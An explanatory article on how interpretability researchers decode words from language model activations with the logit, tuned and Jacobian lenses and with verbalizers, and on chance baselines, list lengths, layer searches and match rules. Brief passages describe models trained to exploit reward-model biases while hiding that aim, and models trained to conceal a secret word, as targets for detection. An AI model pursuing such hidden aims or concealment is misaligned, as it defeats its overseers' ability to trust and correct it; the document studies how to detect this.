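# Success criteria and chance baselines for decoding words from language model activations

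## How hidden states are turned into words, and what is then claimed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. In between, the model computes only with vectors, long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent, often by translating them into words. They take a vector from the middle of the computation and run it through a decoder, which returns a list of words or a short text. Sometimes the output contains a telling word that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's answer, and the researchers report having decoded it. How much this finding shows depends on the decoder and on the rules for counting a success.

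### From text to hidden states

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and they all come from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Recent open models have much larger vocabularies, with 128,256 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 and 262,144 in Google's Gemma 3. A common word usually has its own token, and often has several to cover versions with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces.

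Each token becomes a vector of fixed length, 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. The model then passes these vectors, one per token position, through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that model. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that

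$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell,$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as the shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, or activation. A twelve-token prompt in the largest GPT-2 produces 576 of them, which is already a lot of places to look for a word.

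After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are the model's prediction of the next token.

### Three lenses

A lens borrows this final step and applies it too early. The simplest version, the logit lens, comes from a blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*. It takes a hidden state from any layer and sends it straight through the final normalisation and the unembedding:

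$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

This treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. It can work because layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector from halfway up often uses roughly the same coordinate system as one from the top. In GPT-2, the early guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", for example, one guess was "million" where the text had "billion". The post also considered a token's rank in the whole list, because a place in the top 3 or top 10 of about 50,000 tokens is already informative. It added that the lens shows only some of what happens in the model.

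The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M. They also found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically gave some vocabulary items more probability than the model's final output did, with a divergence of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. This bias matters when looking for a particular word, because a token that the lens always overweights will appear in readouts whatever the prompt was.

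Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens output at layer $\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens therefore forecasts that prediction from the hidden state at an intermediate layer.

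The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the newest of the three. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026 for work on Anthropic's Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives: it records how much each number in an output vector changes when each number in an input vector changes slightly. Here the input is $h_{\ell,t}$, the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is $z_{t'}$, the final residual stream at the same position or any later one, $t'$. The method computes this table over a thousand passages of ordinary text and averages:

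$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\; t \le t'}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

The result is a single matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, multiply it by that matrix and carry on as before:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

In practice, the default version takes the derivatives at the second-to-last layer, because including the final layer sometimes added noise. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

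On a single prompt, a hidden state's effect on later output combines a general tendency to make the model say some word with effects specific to that context. Averaging over many unrelated contexts leaves mostly the general tendency. The top of a J-lens list therefore shows words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later, if the context calls for them. The list is a poor guide to the next token, and the J-lens did worst of the three methods through most of the network on the measure that the tuned lens is trained to optimize.

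The tuned lens and the J-lens are both linear maps toward the end of the model, but they give different lists of words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic solicited, explains why. The tuned lens is fitted to predict final states from earlier ones, so it picks up everything that tends to accompany a state by the end, including results that later layers have yet to compute. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a nudge too small to set off that further processing, so it mostly passes on what the state already holds. On one prompt for which the model had to get from Mars to its colour, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the network onward, with "Mars" lower on the list or absent. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant $b_\ell$,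 which is the same for every input.

A small side-by-side comparison comes from *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site. Its author gave Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and looked at the top eight tokens of each readout. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" entered the list at layer 21, held first place from layer 22 to 24, and then gave way to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". A researcher who had stopped at layer 24 would have found the spider with one lens and missed it with the other. (Whether "spiders" counts as "spider" is a further question.)

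Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens revealed hidden intermediate words more reliably than the other two lenses on all six of their prompt sets, but it shares some of those lenses' weaknesses. Its readouts are noise in roughly the first third of the model, and all three lenses converge on the next token in the last few layers. Since each entry is one token, a longer word can appear only as a fragment, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". The review predicts that the J-lens will miss some concepts and produce false positives, and requests data on how often.

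### Verbalizers

A verbalizer is a language model that receives hidden states as part of its input and describes them in words instead of producing a ranked list. Patchscopes, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey, requires no extra training. The researcher writes a prompt with an obvious pattern, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and during the computation replaces the hidden state at the question mark with the one under study. If the model continues the pattern, it outputs a word for what the inserted state contains. Because the model was never trained with inserted states, its answers can degrade.

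LatentQA collects hidden states from prompts with known content, pairs them with questions and answers about that content, and fine-tunes a model, the verbalizer, to answer the questions from the hidden states. For example, one prompt told a model to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The verbalizer had to use the hidden state at the end of that instruction to describe how the assistant crafts its responses.

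A verbalizer's output depends on the question and on its training. It can return a phrase where a lens returns a fragment, which is an advantage. But it also uses a language model's knowledge of the world, and it can infer far more than a lens can. Barez and colleagues warn that a verbalizer may in effect rebuild the original prompt from the hidden state and then infer the answer from that prompt, and they cite recent studies that found this failure severe and widespread.

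### What stands behind "Spain was decoded"

The correct completion of the prompt "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is" is "Madrid". A person would get there by first identifying the country as Spain, which the prompt never mentions. Researchers call this a two-hop prompt, and *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) calls the unstated middle step the bridge entity. Such prompts are popular because the researcher knows in advance which word to look for, in this case "Spain".

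Suppose a paper reports decoding the word "Spain" from a model's hidden states. That claim depends on at least six decisions, each of which can be made strictly or leniently.

| Decision | Strict version | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Spain", fixed in advance | Spain, Barcelona, Catalonia or Europe, whichever appears |
| Position | The last token of the prompt | Any token from "Sagrada" onward |
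| Layers | One, chosen on other prompts | All of them |
| List length k | 1 | 100 |
| Match rule | The exact token "Spain" | Anything a judge finds related, such as "Spanish" or "España" |
| Comparison | How often "Spain" appears when the prompt concerns another country | None |

A study that took the right-hand column throughout could print the same sentence as one that took the left.

Studies need to choose decoding targets carefully, because the intermediate step in a prompt (the bridge) can resemble the final answer. One of the hundred two-step prompts in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) asks for the capital of the country containing Cancun. The bridge is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City, so any lens that reads the next token would find "Mexico" whether or not the model took the middle step. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) has a prompt that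 asks which language people speak in the country whose capital is Madrid. The bridge is Spain and the answer is Spanish, so a match rule that accepts related forms would count the answer as the bridge. In their comparison of lenses, Gurnee and colleagues guarded against the most obvious form of this problem by using only intermediates that were neither in the input nor identical to the predicted output.

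Position also matters, because models appear to look up facts about a name as soon as they have read it, before the question appears. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of Michael Jordan, where the residual stream holds both basketball and Chicago by the end of the name. Likewise, "Spain" might be present at the token "Familia" even if the prompt went on to ask who designed the church. Finding "Spain" at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce the capital, would be more interesting.

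Three terms describe the counting. The *rank* of a target in a readout is its place when the tokens stand in order of score, with 1 at the top. *Hit@k* is 1 if the rank is k or better and 0 otherwise; averaged over cases, it is a rate. *Pass@k* allows for a search over several readouts. It is the share of targets that reach the top k in at least one of the places searched. For $N$ targets, with $S_i$ the set of layers and positions searched for target $i$,

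$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\min_{s \in S_i} \text{rank}_i(s) \le k\right].$$

The minimum in that formula can turn a miss into a success. For example, at the last token of the Sagrada Familia prompt, "Spain" might have rank 4,000 at layer 12, 60 at layer 20, 7 at layer 24, 2 at layer 28 and 35 at layer 32. With k set to 10, a researcher who had chosen layer 32 beforehand would record a miss, while one who searched all five layers would record a success from the same hidden states. Here k is the length of the list, not the number of attempts at a problem as in pass@k for code generation, and the name does not include the number of places searched.

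Gurnee and colleagues define pass@k as a search over all layers at one chosen position. Other experiments in the same paper use different criteria: one requires first place at any layer and any position, another the top 10, a third the top 3, and a fourth the top 5 anywhere in the response. Each criterion may suit its purpose, but a 60% success rate under one is not comparable with 60% under another.

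A 60% success rate also means little without a *null baseline*, the success rate of the same procedure when the thing claimed is absent by construction. If a lens ranked Gemma 3's 262,144 tokens at random, "Spain" would land in the top 10 of a given readout about once in 26,000 tries. Real lenses do not rank tokens at random, as the bias in GPT-Neo shows, and most studies look at more than one readout, so researchers have to measure the baseline.

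The baseline also has to match the claim. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude models copy an unrelated sentence while "thinking about" a target, such as citrus fruits, and counted how often the target ranked first in the J-lens. When the prompt neither mentioned the target nor gave an instruction to think about it, the rate was about zero. In two of the three tasks, merely mentioning the target put it first on most trials, and the explicit instruction raised that rate only modestly. The near-zero baseline supports the claim that something in the prompt put the word there. The rate after a mention alone is the better baseline for the claim that the models followed an instruction to think about the target.

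### Readable, supplied by the model, used by the model

People draw three different conclusions from a result like "Spain was decoded", and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the word is readable from the hidden state, meaning that a particular decoder, under a given match rule, recovers "Spain" more often when it should be there than when it should not. This claim is about the state and the decoder together. Comparison with a null baseline that holds the rest of the procedure fixed is enough to support it.

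A stronger conclusion is that the information comes from the model under study, but it could also come from the decoding method or the prompt. A verbalizer that recovers only the words "Sagrada Familia" from the hidden state can answer "Spain" from its own general knowledge. The answer would be correct, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had worked out the country. Anyone who knows the church could also infer Spain from the prompt. To support the stronger claim, a study has to show that the hidden state adds something to what a competent reader could get from the text alone. The logit lens and the J-lens are less prone to the first problem because neither stores such facts, but a prompt full of Spanish associations may still raise the rank of "Spain" without the model having identified the country as a step toward the answer.

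The strongest conclusion is that the model uses what the researcher decoded. For the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", Yang and colleagues tested separately whether the model identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder and whether it uses what it knows about his mother to complete the sentence. Barez and colleagues point out that any decoder may pick up leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with the notion of a capital and arrive at Paris directly, so that "France" would be readable even though the model never identified the country as a separate step. The reviewer thinks this unlikely for the Claude results, but suspects that something similar weakened an attempt to reproduce them on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Only an intervention can settle such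 questions. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer to a question about legs changed from 8 to 6.

Failure to decode a word is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information. When the same researchers had a model continue a passage with fixed line widths, it broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of the line's length. Yet no number appeared near the top of the J-lens readout anywhere in the prompt.

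## How many guesses a decoder gets: list length, layers and positions

The simplest null baseline is a lens that puts the whole vocabulary in random order. We can calculate how often it would succeed by counting, without running an experiment, and see how quickly hits become unsurprising as the criterion becomes more generous.

### The odds for a single list

Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $k$ the length of the list. If a decoder ranks the tokens at random, a given token is in the top $k$ with probability $k/V$. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the probability is 0.0008% for first place, 0.008% for the top 10 and 0.08% for the top 100.

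Studies often accept more than one token, for instance "Spain" with and without a leading space. With $m$ accepted tokens it is easier to count the misses. There are $\binom{V}{k}$ possible sets of tokens for the top $k$, and $\binom{V-m}{k}$ of them contain none of the accepted ones. Therefore

$$P(\text{hit}) = 1-\frac{\binom{V-m}{k}}{\binom{V}{k}} \approx \frac{mk}{V}.$$

The approximation works when $mk$ is much smaller than $V$. With five accepted tokens and a list of 100, the chance is 0.39%, almost exactly five times the chance for one token.

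The same numbers can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. A hit for a single accepted token carries $\log_2(V/k)$ bits, which is about 17 for first place, 13.6 for the top 10 and 10.3 for the top 100. Doubling the list length removes one bit, and doubling the number of accepted tokens removes very nearly one. A random ranking would put "Spain" in the top 100 about once in 1,300 tries, so even $k=100$ is a fairly demanding test for one list chosen in advance, but most studies look at many lists.

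### Searching layers and positions

If one readout produces a hit with probability $p$, and $n$ readouts are independent, all of them miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one hit is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Take a model with 32 layers and a researcher who looks at ten token positions, which makes 320 readouts.

| Readouts searched | k = 1, one token | k = 10, one token | k = 100, one token | k = 100, five tokens |
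|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008% | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.39% |
| 32 (all layers, one position) | 0.025% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 320 (all layers, ten positions) | 0.25% | 2.5% | 22% | 71% |

In the bottom right corner, a random ranking succeeds more often than it fails. The researcher has 320 lists of 100 tokens each and accepts any of five tokens, so the expected number of hits is $nmk/V$, or about 1.25. A hit there carries half a bit of information. Even with one accepted token and a top-10 list, searching all 320 lists reduces the information in a hit from 13.6 bits to 5.3.

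A researcher can solve the formula for $k$ to find the longest list that keeps the chance of a random hit below a chosen limit. For a limit of 1% over 320 readouts, $k$ can be at most 4 with one accepted token. With five accepted tokens, the chance is 1.2% even when $k = 1$, so no list length meets the limit.

Some papers report the best rank that a word reached at any layer or position. Under random ranking, the median best rank over $n$ readouts is $V(1-2^{-1/n})$, which is about 64,000 for a single readout, 2,750 for 32 readouts and 280 for 320. A best rank of 250 in a short prompt is therefore about what chance would produce.

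The count $n$ should include places that the researcher looked at but left out of the write-up. *jacobian-lens*, the code that accompanies the J-lens paper, draws a grid with a cell for every layer and position and lets the user click on a word to follow its rank through all of them. This is a good way to explore, but someone who finds the best position in the grid and then reports a test at "one position" should count every cell they searched. Accepting any one of several texts from a verbalizer also multiplies the guesses.

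### Why the formula is only a guide

Readouts from the same prompt are not independent. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vectors at neighbouring layers are similar and produce similar lists. If all 32 layers gave identical lists, searching them would amount to one guess. If they agreed in blocks of four, the 320 readouts would amount to 80 guesses, and the 71% in the table would fall to 27%. However dependent the readouts are, the chance is at most $np$ and at least the chance for a single readout.

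Measurements by Gurnee and colleagues give some idea of how much the lists from different layers and positions overlap. In the middle layers of Claude, the top J-lens token tends to persist from one position to the next, much more than it does when the positions are shuffled. In another experiment, the model read a list of unrelated words, and they counted how many of the words read so far were in the top 25 at each comma. They found one or two at a single layer, and around six when they pooled the layers between 38% and 92% of the way up the network, the band in which they find coherent J-lens content. That band contains about fourteen of the 25 evenly spaced layers they report on, so fourteen times as many lists gave three to six times as many words. These words were in the prompt, so the figures are not false-positive rates, but they suggest that an extra layer adds something less than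 a full extra guess.

The formula also assumes that all words are equally likely to rank highly, which isn't true of a real lens, so it can understate some words' chance of a hit. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* points out that taking the top $k$ favours tokens whose scores vary a lot, and suggests that English words might outrank their foreign equivalents partly for this reason. As an illustration, if scores followed a bell curve and one token's scores had the same average as the rest but a 20% wider spread, that token would enter the top 100 about five times as often as an ordinary one. Over 320 independent readouts, its chance of a hit would be about 74%, against 22% in the table, even if the prompt were unrelated to it.

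The topic of a text can raise a word's rank in the same way. When Claude narrated its own stream of consciousness, Gurnee and colleagues found "thinking" in the top 10 at 58% of the combinations of layer and position they examined, and "conscious" at 7%. At that 7% rate, a search for "conscious" over 32 such combinations would find it at least once about nine times in ten if the combinations were independent. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this inflation by reporting the share of combinations where a word appears, rather than only that it appeared somewhere.

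The true chance rate may be lower than the formula's estimate, because the readouts repeat each other, or far higher, because the lens or the topic makes the word more likely to appear. The formula is most useful for planning. To measure the actual rate, researchers have to run the same search for words that shouldn't be there, or shuffle the targets between prompts.

### Ways to search less

The obvious remedy is to choose the layers or positions beforehand. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognise dangerous requests, computes all its internal measures at the last token before the model's response begins. In the example above, using a single position would reduce the search from 320 readouts to 32. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead restricts the layers to the 38–92% band already published for Claude, so that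 its own labels don't affect the choice. It also scores a set of control words. However, a band taken from another model may miss the right layers.

Researchers can also combine a word's ranks from all the layers into one number. The earlier example had "Spain" at ranks 4,000, 60, 7, 2 and 35 in five layers, so its best rank is 2 and its median rank is 35. A single layer can produce a good best rank by chance, but a good median requires good ranks in at least half the layers. Gurnee and colleagues use the median in some experiments. For example, when Claude was playing a character, they checked whether "disclaimer" or "fictional" was in the top 10 after taking the median over layers.

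However, a median across layers will miss a word that ranks high in only a few of them. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens's top guess was 21 about 71% of the way up the network, 42 a little later, and 49 only in the final layers. For a sequence like this, searching over layers makes sense because the researcher doesn't know exactly where each step will appear. But the search gives the decoder more guesses, so the researcher has to compensate with a shorter list or a measured baseline.

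A compromise is to require a hit in at least two readouts. With 32 independent layers, five accepted tokens and $k=100$, this would lower the chance rate from 12% to 0.7%. Gurnee and colleagues similarly instructed an automated auditor to trust an idea more if it recurs across several layers or nearby positions. But adjacent layers will repeat a false hit about as readily as a true one, so hits in two neighbouring layers are weak confirmation, and two hits far apart are better.

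### Six prompt sets and three lenses

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the most systematic test of the J-lens against rival methods. The test uses six sets of prompts, labelled multihop, association, multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry and typo. Each prompt requires the model to compute an intermediate concept that the researchers know in advance, always a single-token word. They choose one position per prompt and search all the layers there.

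They don't settle on one $k$. They compute pass@k over a range of values, plot it against $\log k$, and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the word first scores 1. It helps to see what this does to a single target whose best rank is $r$. Its curve is zero until $k$ reaches $r$ and one from there on. If the range ends at $K$, the area is

$$1-\frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

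for ranks up to $K$, and zero beyond. The overall score is the average of this quantity over the targets. Halving a rank always earns the same credit, whether it goes from 2 to 1 or from 200 to 100. (The measure has nothing to do with the area under a ROC curve, which describes how well a score separates two groups and equals 0.5 for guessing.)

The J-lens beat the logit lens by a modest margin on multihop and association and by a substantial one on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets the readout position is a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the hidden word, so a lens that predicts the next token has little chance of naming that word. A J-lens averaged over as few as ten passages still beat both other lenses, so the ranking doesn't depend on a large fitting corpus. The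 default recipe did slightly better on this task than the alternatives the team tried, so choosing it may have favored the J-lens, but the recipes differed little.

The paper shows the scores in a bar chart and discusses them in words, but a small reproduction gives exact figures. *The Jacobian lens*, a page in an online tutorial on language models, fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B on 100 Wikipedia passages and ran the same six prompt sets, taking the best rank over 23 layers. It did not include the tuned lens.

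| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The rank that a score of 0.53 represents depends on the upper limit of $k$. If the limit is 1,000, the geometric mean of the best ranks is about 26, counting anything worse than 1,000 as 1,000. The logit lens's score of 0.262 corresponds to about 160. If the limit is 100, these ranks are about 9 and 30. With either limit, the J-lens is clearly ahead on the first four sets.

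The lead on poetry, 0.039 to 0.031, may mean nothing, because both scores are close to what a random ranking could get. A random ranking scores above zero on this measure because the search over layers gives it 23 tries. Assuming a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and independent layers, it would score about 0.025 with a range up to 1,000 and about 0.004 with a range up to 100. Qwen's vocabulary is larger, which lowers both figures. The tutorial also says that neither lens reads much on the two hardest sets.

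It also says that a higher score means the word becomes readable earlier and at more layers. This is a misreading, because the score uses only the best rank and discards the layer where it occurred. A lens gets full marks whether it shows "Mars" at one late layer or from the middle of the network onward. The review similarly objects that accepting any layer in the original comparison hides the J-lens's advantage at earlier layers, because intermediates probably remain in the hidden state until late layers, where the logit lens works well. The reviewer notes that a J-lens restricted to the current token scored only mildly better than the logit lens, although the paper's authors considered it better in earlier layers. Searching over layers can therefore make a lens look better than chance when it isn't, and make two lenses look more alike than they are. A layer-by-layer comparison is better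 for showing how performance varies with depth. In the tutorial's version, the J-lens gave the better rank for 59.5% of intermediates at layer 17, its best layer, against 15.8% in the early layers.

### What a contest between lenses leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues compare the three lenses with one another but don't report the rate for unrelated words on this test. Neither the tutorial nor the *jacobian-lens* README gives that rate, but the repository contains the prompt sets, so anyone with a fitted lens could calculate it by scoring each prompt with the wrong targets.

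Despite this omission, pure luck is not a great worry. The test has one position, single-token targets and, with the paper's usual sampling, 25 layers. With a vocabulary of 128,256, a random ranking would pass about 0.2% of the time at $k=10$, 2% at $k=100$ and 18% at $k=1{,}000$. If the curve extends to $k=1{,}000$, results at that end deserve less trust.

The more serious possibility is that some lenses produce plausible words more freely than others. For example, one lens might recover 60% of the targets and 30% of unrelated nouns, while another recovers 50% of the targets and 5% of the nouns. The first would win on targets alone, but a hit from the second is far more informative. This is a realistic concern for these three lenses because the tuned lens fills its list with whitespace where the next token is a line break. Any lens that tends to show content words will beat it there, whether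 or not they are the right words.

The comparison supports the relative claim that, on these prompts and with the same search and list lengths, the J-lens ranks the expected words higher than the other two lenses do. It doesn't establish what share of the J-lens's successes would have happened by chance, or how far to trust a hit on a new prompt. The paper has other evidence that the J-lens picks out the right words, since replacing one intermediate with another along J-lens directions often changes the model's answer accordingly. But that evidence covers only those words in those prompts, and it doesn't provide a false-positive rate for reading the lists.

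Which lens does better also depends on the target. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested at each layer whether a lens recovered the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts, and the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. Despite the title, this agrees with the original paper's result for next tokens. A lens can be better at recovering hidden intermediates and worse at recovering next tokens, so a claim that one lens is better should specify the target.

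In the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues show the value of a control. They told Claude not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, and searched the top 5 at every copied token and all layers of the middle band. "Damn" appeared in 82% of trials. That rate alone would be hard to judge because the search was so wide, but the same search never found "damn" when Claude was told to think about the concept. The concept's own name reached the top 5 in nearly every trial under both instructions, so finding it gave almost no evidence of which instruction Claude had received.

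### How long should the list be?

The usual argument for a long list is that a hidden state can hold several concepts at once, but only one can rank first. There is good evidence that a hidden state can hold several concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, words for both appeared in the same readout, alternating down the ranking. A rule that counted only the top-ranked word would have missed one of the two topics.

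In a more practical case, other researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's responses, the J-lens list was mostly words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", which are normal at that point. The relevant words, "reward" and "bias", were further down, within the top 25. In a comparison model without the hidden aim, neither word reached the top 25 on any prompt. A list of 25 was therefore needed to find these words, and it produced no false positives for them in the comparison model.

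Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by rebuilding hidden states from as few of these vectors as possible, adding one at a time. After about 25, in the median case, another vector improved the result no more than a random direction would. This is a reason to look well beyond first place, but also a reason to stop near 25. A somewhat longer list is reasonable, because the count varies with context and because a ranked list is more repetitive than the reconstruction, so several near-synonyms can push a separate concept down. But $k=100$ is four times the estimate, so the number of concepts a model holds isn't enough to justify it.

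The 25 vectors in a list represent fewer than 25 distinct ideas. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the list contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". At a single layer, as noted above, the top 25 contained only one or two of the unrelated words the model had read. A long list seems to consist mostly of words related to a few ideas, and a researcher could mistake many of them for separate findings.

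Lists of related words give the clearest measure of how much extra guesses weaken a test. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read 80 words from one category, such as animals, and counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer of the middle band. Within the first few items, nearly all 80 words were present, including ones the model had not yet read. They reasonably interpret this as the model representing the category. But it also means that a hit on "otter" would have been almost guaranteed whether or not the word had appeared. With 25 guesses at each of these layers, the test could detect the category "animal" but could hardly distinguish one animal from another. The random-ranking formula does not account for this, and gives a 0.3% chance of a hit for one token with $k=25$ and fourteen layers.

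How large $k$ can be therefore depends on what a hit is meant to show. A long list is fine for showing that the activations represent something related to animals. But if a hit is meant to show that they represent a spider specifically, the list has to be short enough, or the search limited to few enough layers and positions, that "ant" and "beetle" would usually not count as hits.

### Summaries of the ranking

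The common ways to summarize recorded ranks in a single number measure different things. Hit@k depends only on whether each rank is within the top k. Mean reciprocal rank averages $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The median rank gives the middle case and doesn't show how good the best ranks are or how bad the worst are. The area under the curve of hit@k against $\log k$ gives equal weight to equal proportional improvements in rank, within the plotted range of k.

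In this invented example, three lenses each have five targets. Lens A ranks the targets 1, 1, 150, 400 and 3,000; lens B ranks them 6, 8, 9, 40 and 70; and lens C ranks them 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15.

| Summary | Lens A | Lens B | Lens C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hit@10 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Hit@100 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Median rank | 150 | 9 | 13 |
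| Area against log k, up to 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Each lens is best on at least one measure. Lens A has the highest mean reciprocal rank because it ranks the correct word first twice, and its score would barely change if its other three ranks were a million. Lens C has the largest area but no hits in the top 10. Lens B has the best median and the best hit@10, but at $k=100$ it scores the same as lens C. Ending the range at 100 instead of 1,000 reverses the order of A and B on area, with A at 0.40 and B at 0.39.

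The best summary depends on how people will use the lens. Someone who reads only the top few words of each readout needs hit@k at a small $k$, or the mean reciprocal rank. Someone who wants to know whether a lens carries any signal can learn more from the median or the area, which still reflect an improvement from rank 500 to rank 50. Using the area also prevents anyone from picking the one cutoff at which a favoured lens wins. However, it gives the range from 100 to 1,000 as much weight as the range from 1 to 10, even though few readers would look that far down a list.

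The mean, median and area all depend on how many readouts were searched to get each rank. If $r$ is a target's best rank across 320 readouts, each comparison word also needs its best rank across the same 320 readouts. Publishing the rank of every target and comparison word at each layer and position would let readers apply their own cutoff and see how much the result depends on it.

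## What counts as a match

All the summaries above start from the target's rank, which assumes it is clear which entries in a readout count as the target. Someone looking for "Spain" has to decide whether "spain", "España", "Spanish" or "Iberia" also count. That decision can change a success rate by tens of percentage points, and papers tend to describe it in an appendix.

### From exact tokens to judged similarity

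The rules in this table run roughly from strict to loose.

| Match rule | What counts, for example | What else gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Exact token | "Spain" with a leading space | Almost nothing, but "Spain" without the space is a miss |
| Spelling and spacing variants | "Spain", "spain", "SPAIN" | Words that differ only by a capital, such as "turkey" for Turkey |
| First token of a longer word | "phot" for "photosynthesis" | Other words with the same beginning, such as "photovoltaic" |
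| Translations | "España" or "西班牙" for "Spain" | Words that mean something else in another language (German "Gift" means poison) |
| Synonyms | "automobile", "auto" or "motor" for "car" | Neighbouring meanings, such as the motor of a washing machine |
| List of related words | "Madrid", "flamenco" or "paella" for "Spain" | Anything on the same topic, including the model's answer |
| The answer anywhere in a text | "a country such as France, Spain or Italy" | Passing mentions, strings of guesses, denials |
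| A language model judges similarity | "a Mediterranean country" for "Spain" | Whatever the judge finds close enough |

Real lenses output some words more often than others, so accepting one common word can add more false matches than accepting a dozen rare ones. The number of accepted forms is therefore only a rough guide to how loose a rule is.

Ranking the target against fewer tokens also loosens a rule, even if the rule accepts no new words. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for numbers that two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute while processing a row of meaningless dots. They ranked each target among the numeric tokens only. This makes sense for arithmetic, but a number ranked second among the numeric tokens could be hundredth in the full vocabulary. If a vocabulary of 129,000 tokens includes 1,000 numeric ones, a random ranking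 puts a given number in the top two 0.2% of the time among the numeric tokens, but 0.0016% of the time among all tokens.

Free text needs its own matching rules. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied verbalizers to models that had learned to conceal a secret word, 20 for each of four base models. A verbalizer's training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the hidden state. In this experiment, the verbalizer described the difference between the hidden states of the secretive model and those of the original. The secret word counted as a match only if it appeared as a whole word. This restriction is useful because the secret words include "ship", "rock" and "leaf", which also occur inside "relationship", "rocket" and "leaflet".

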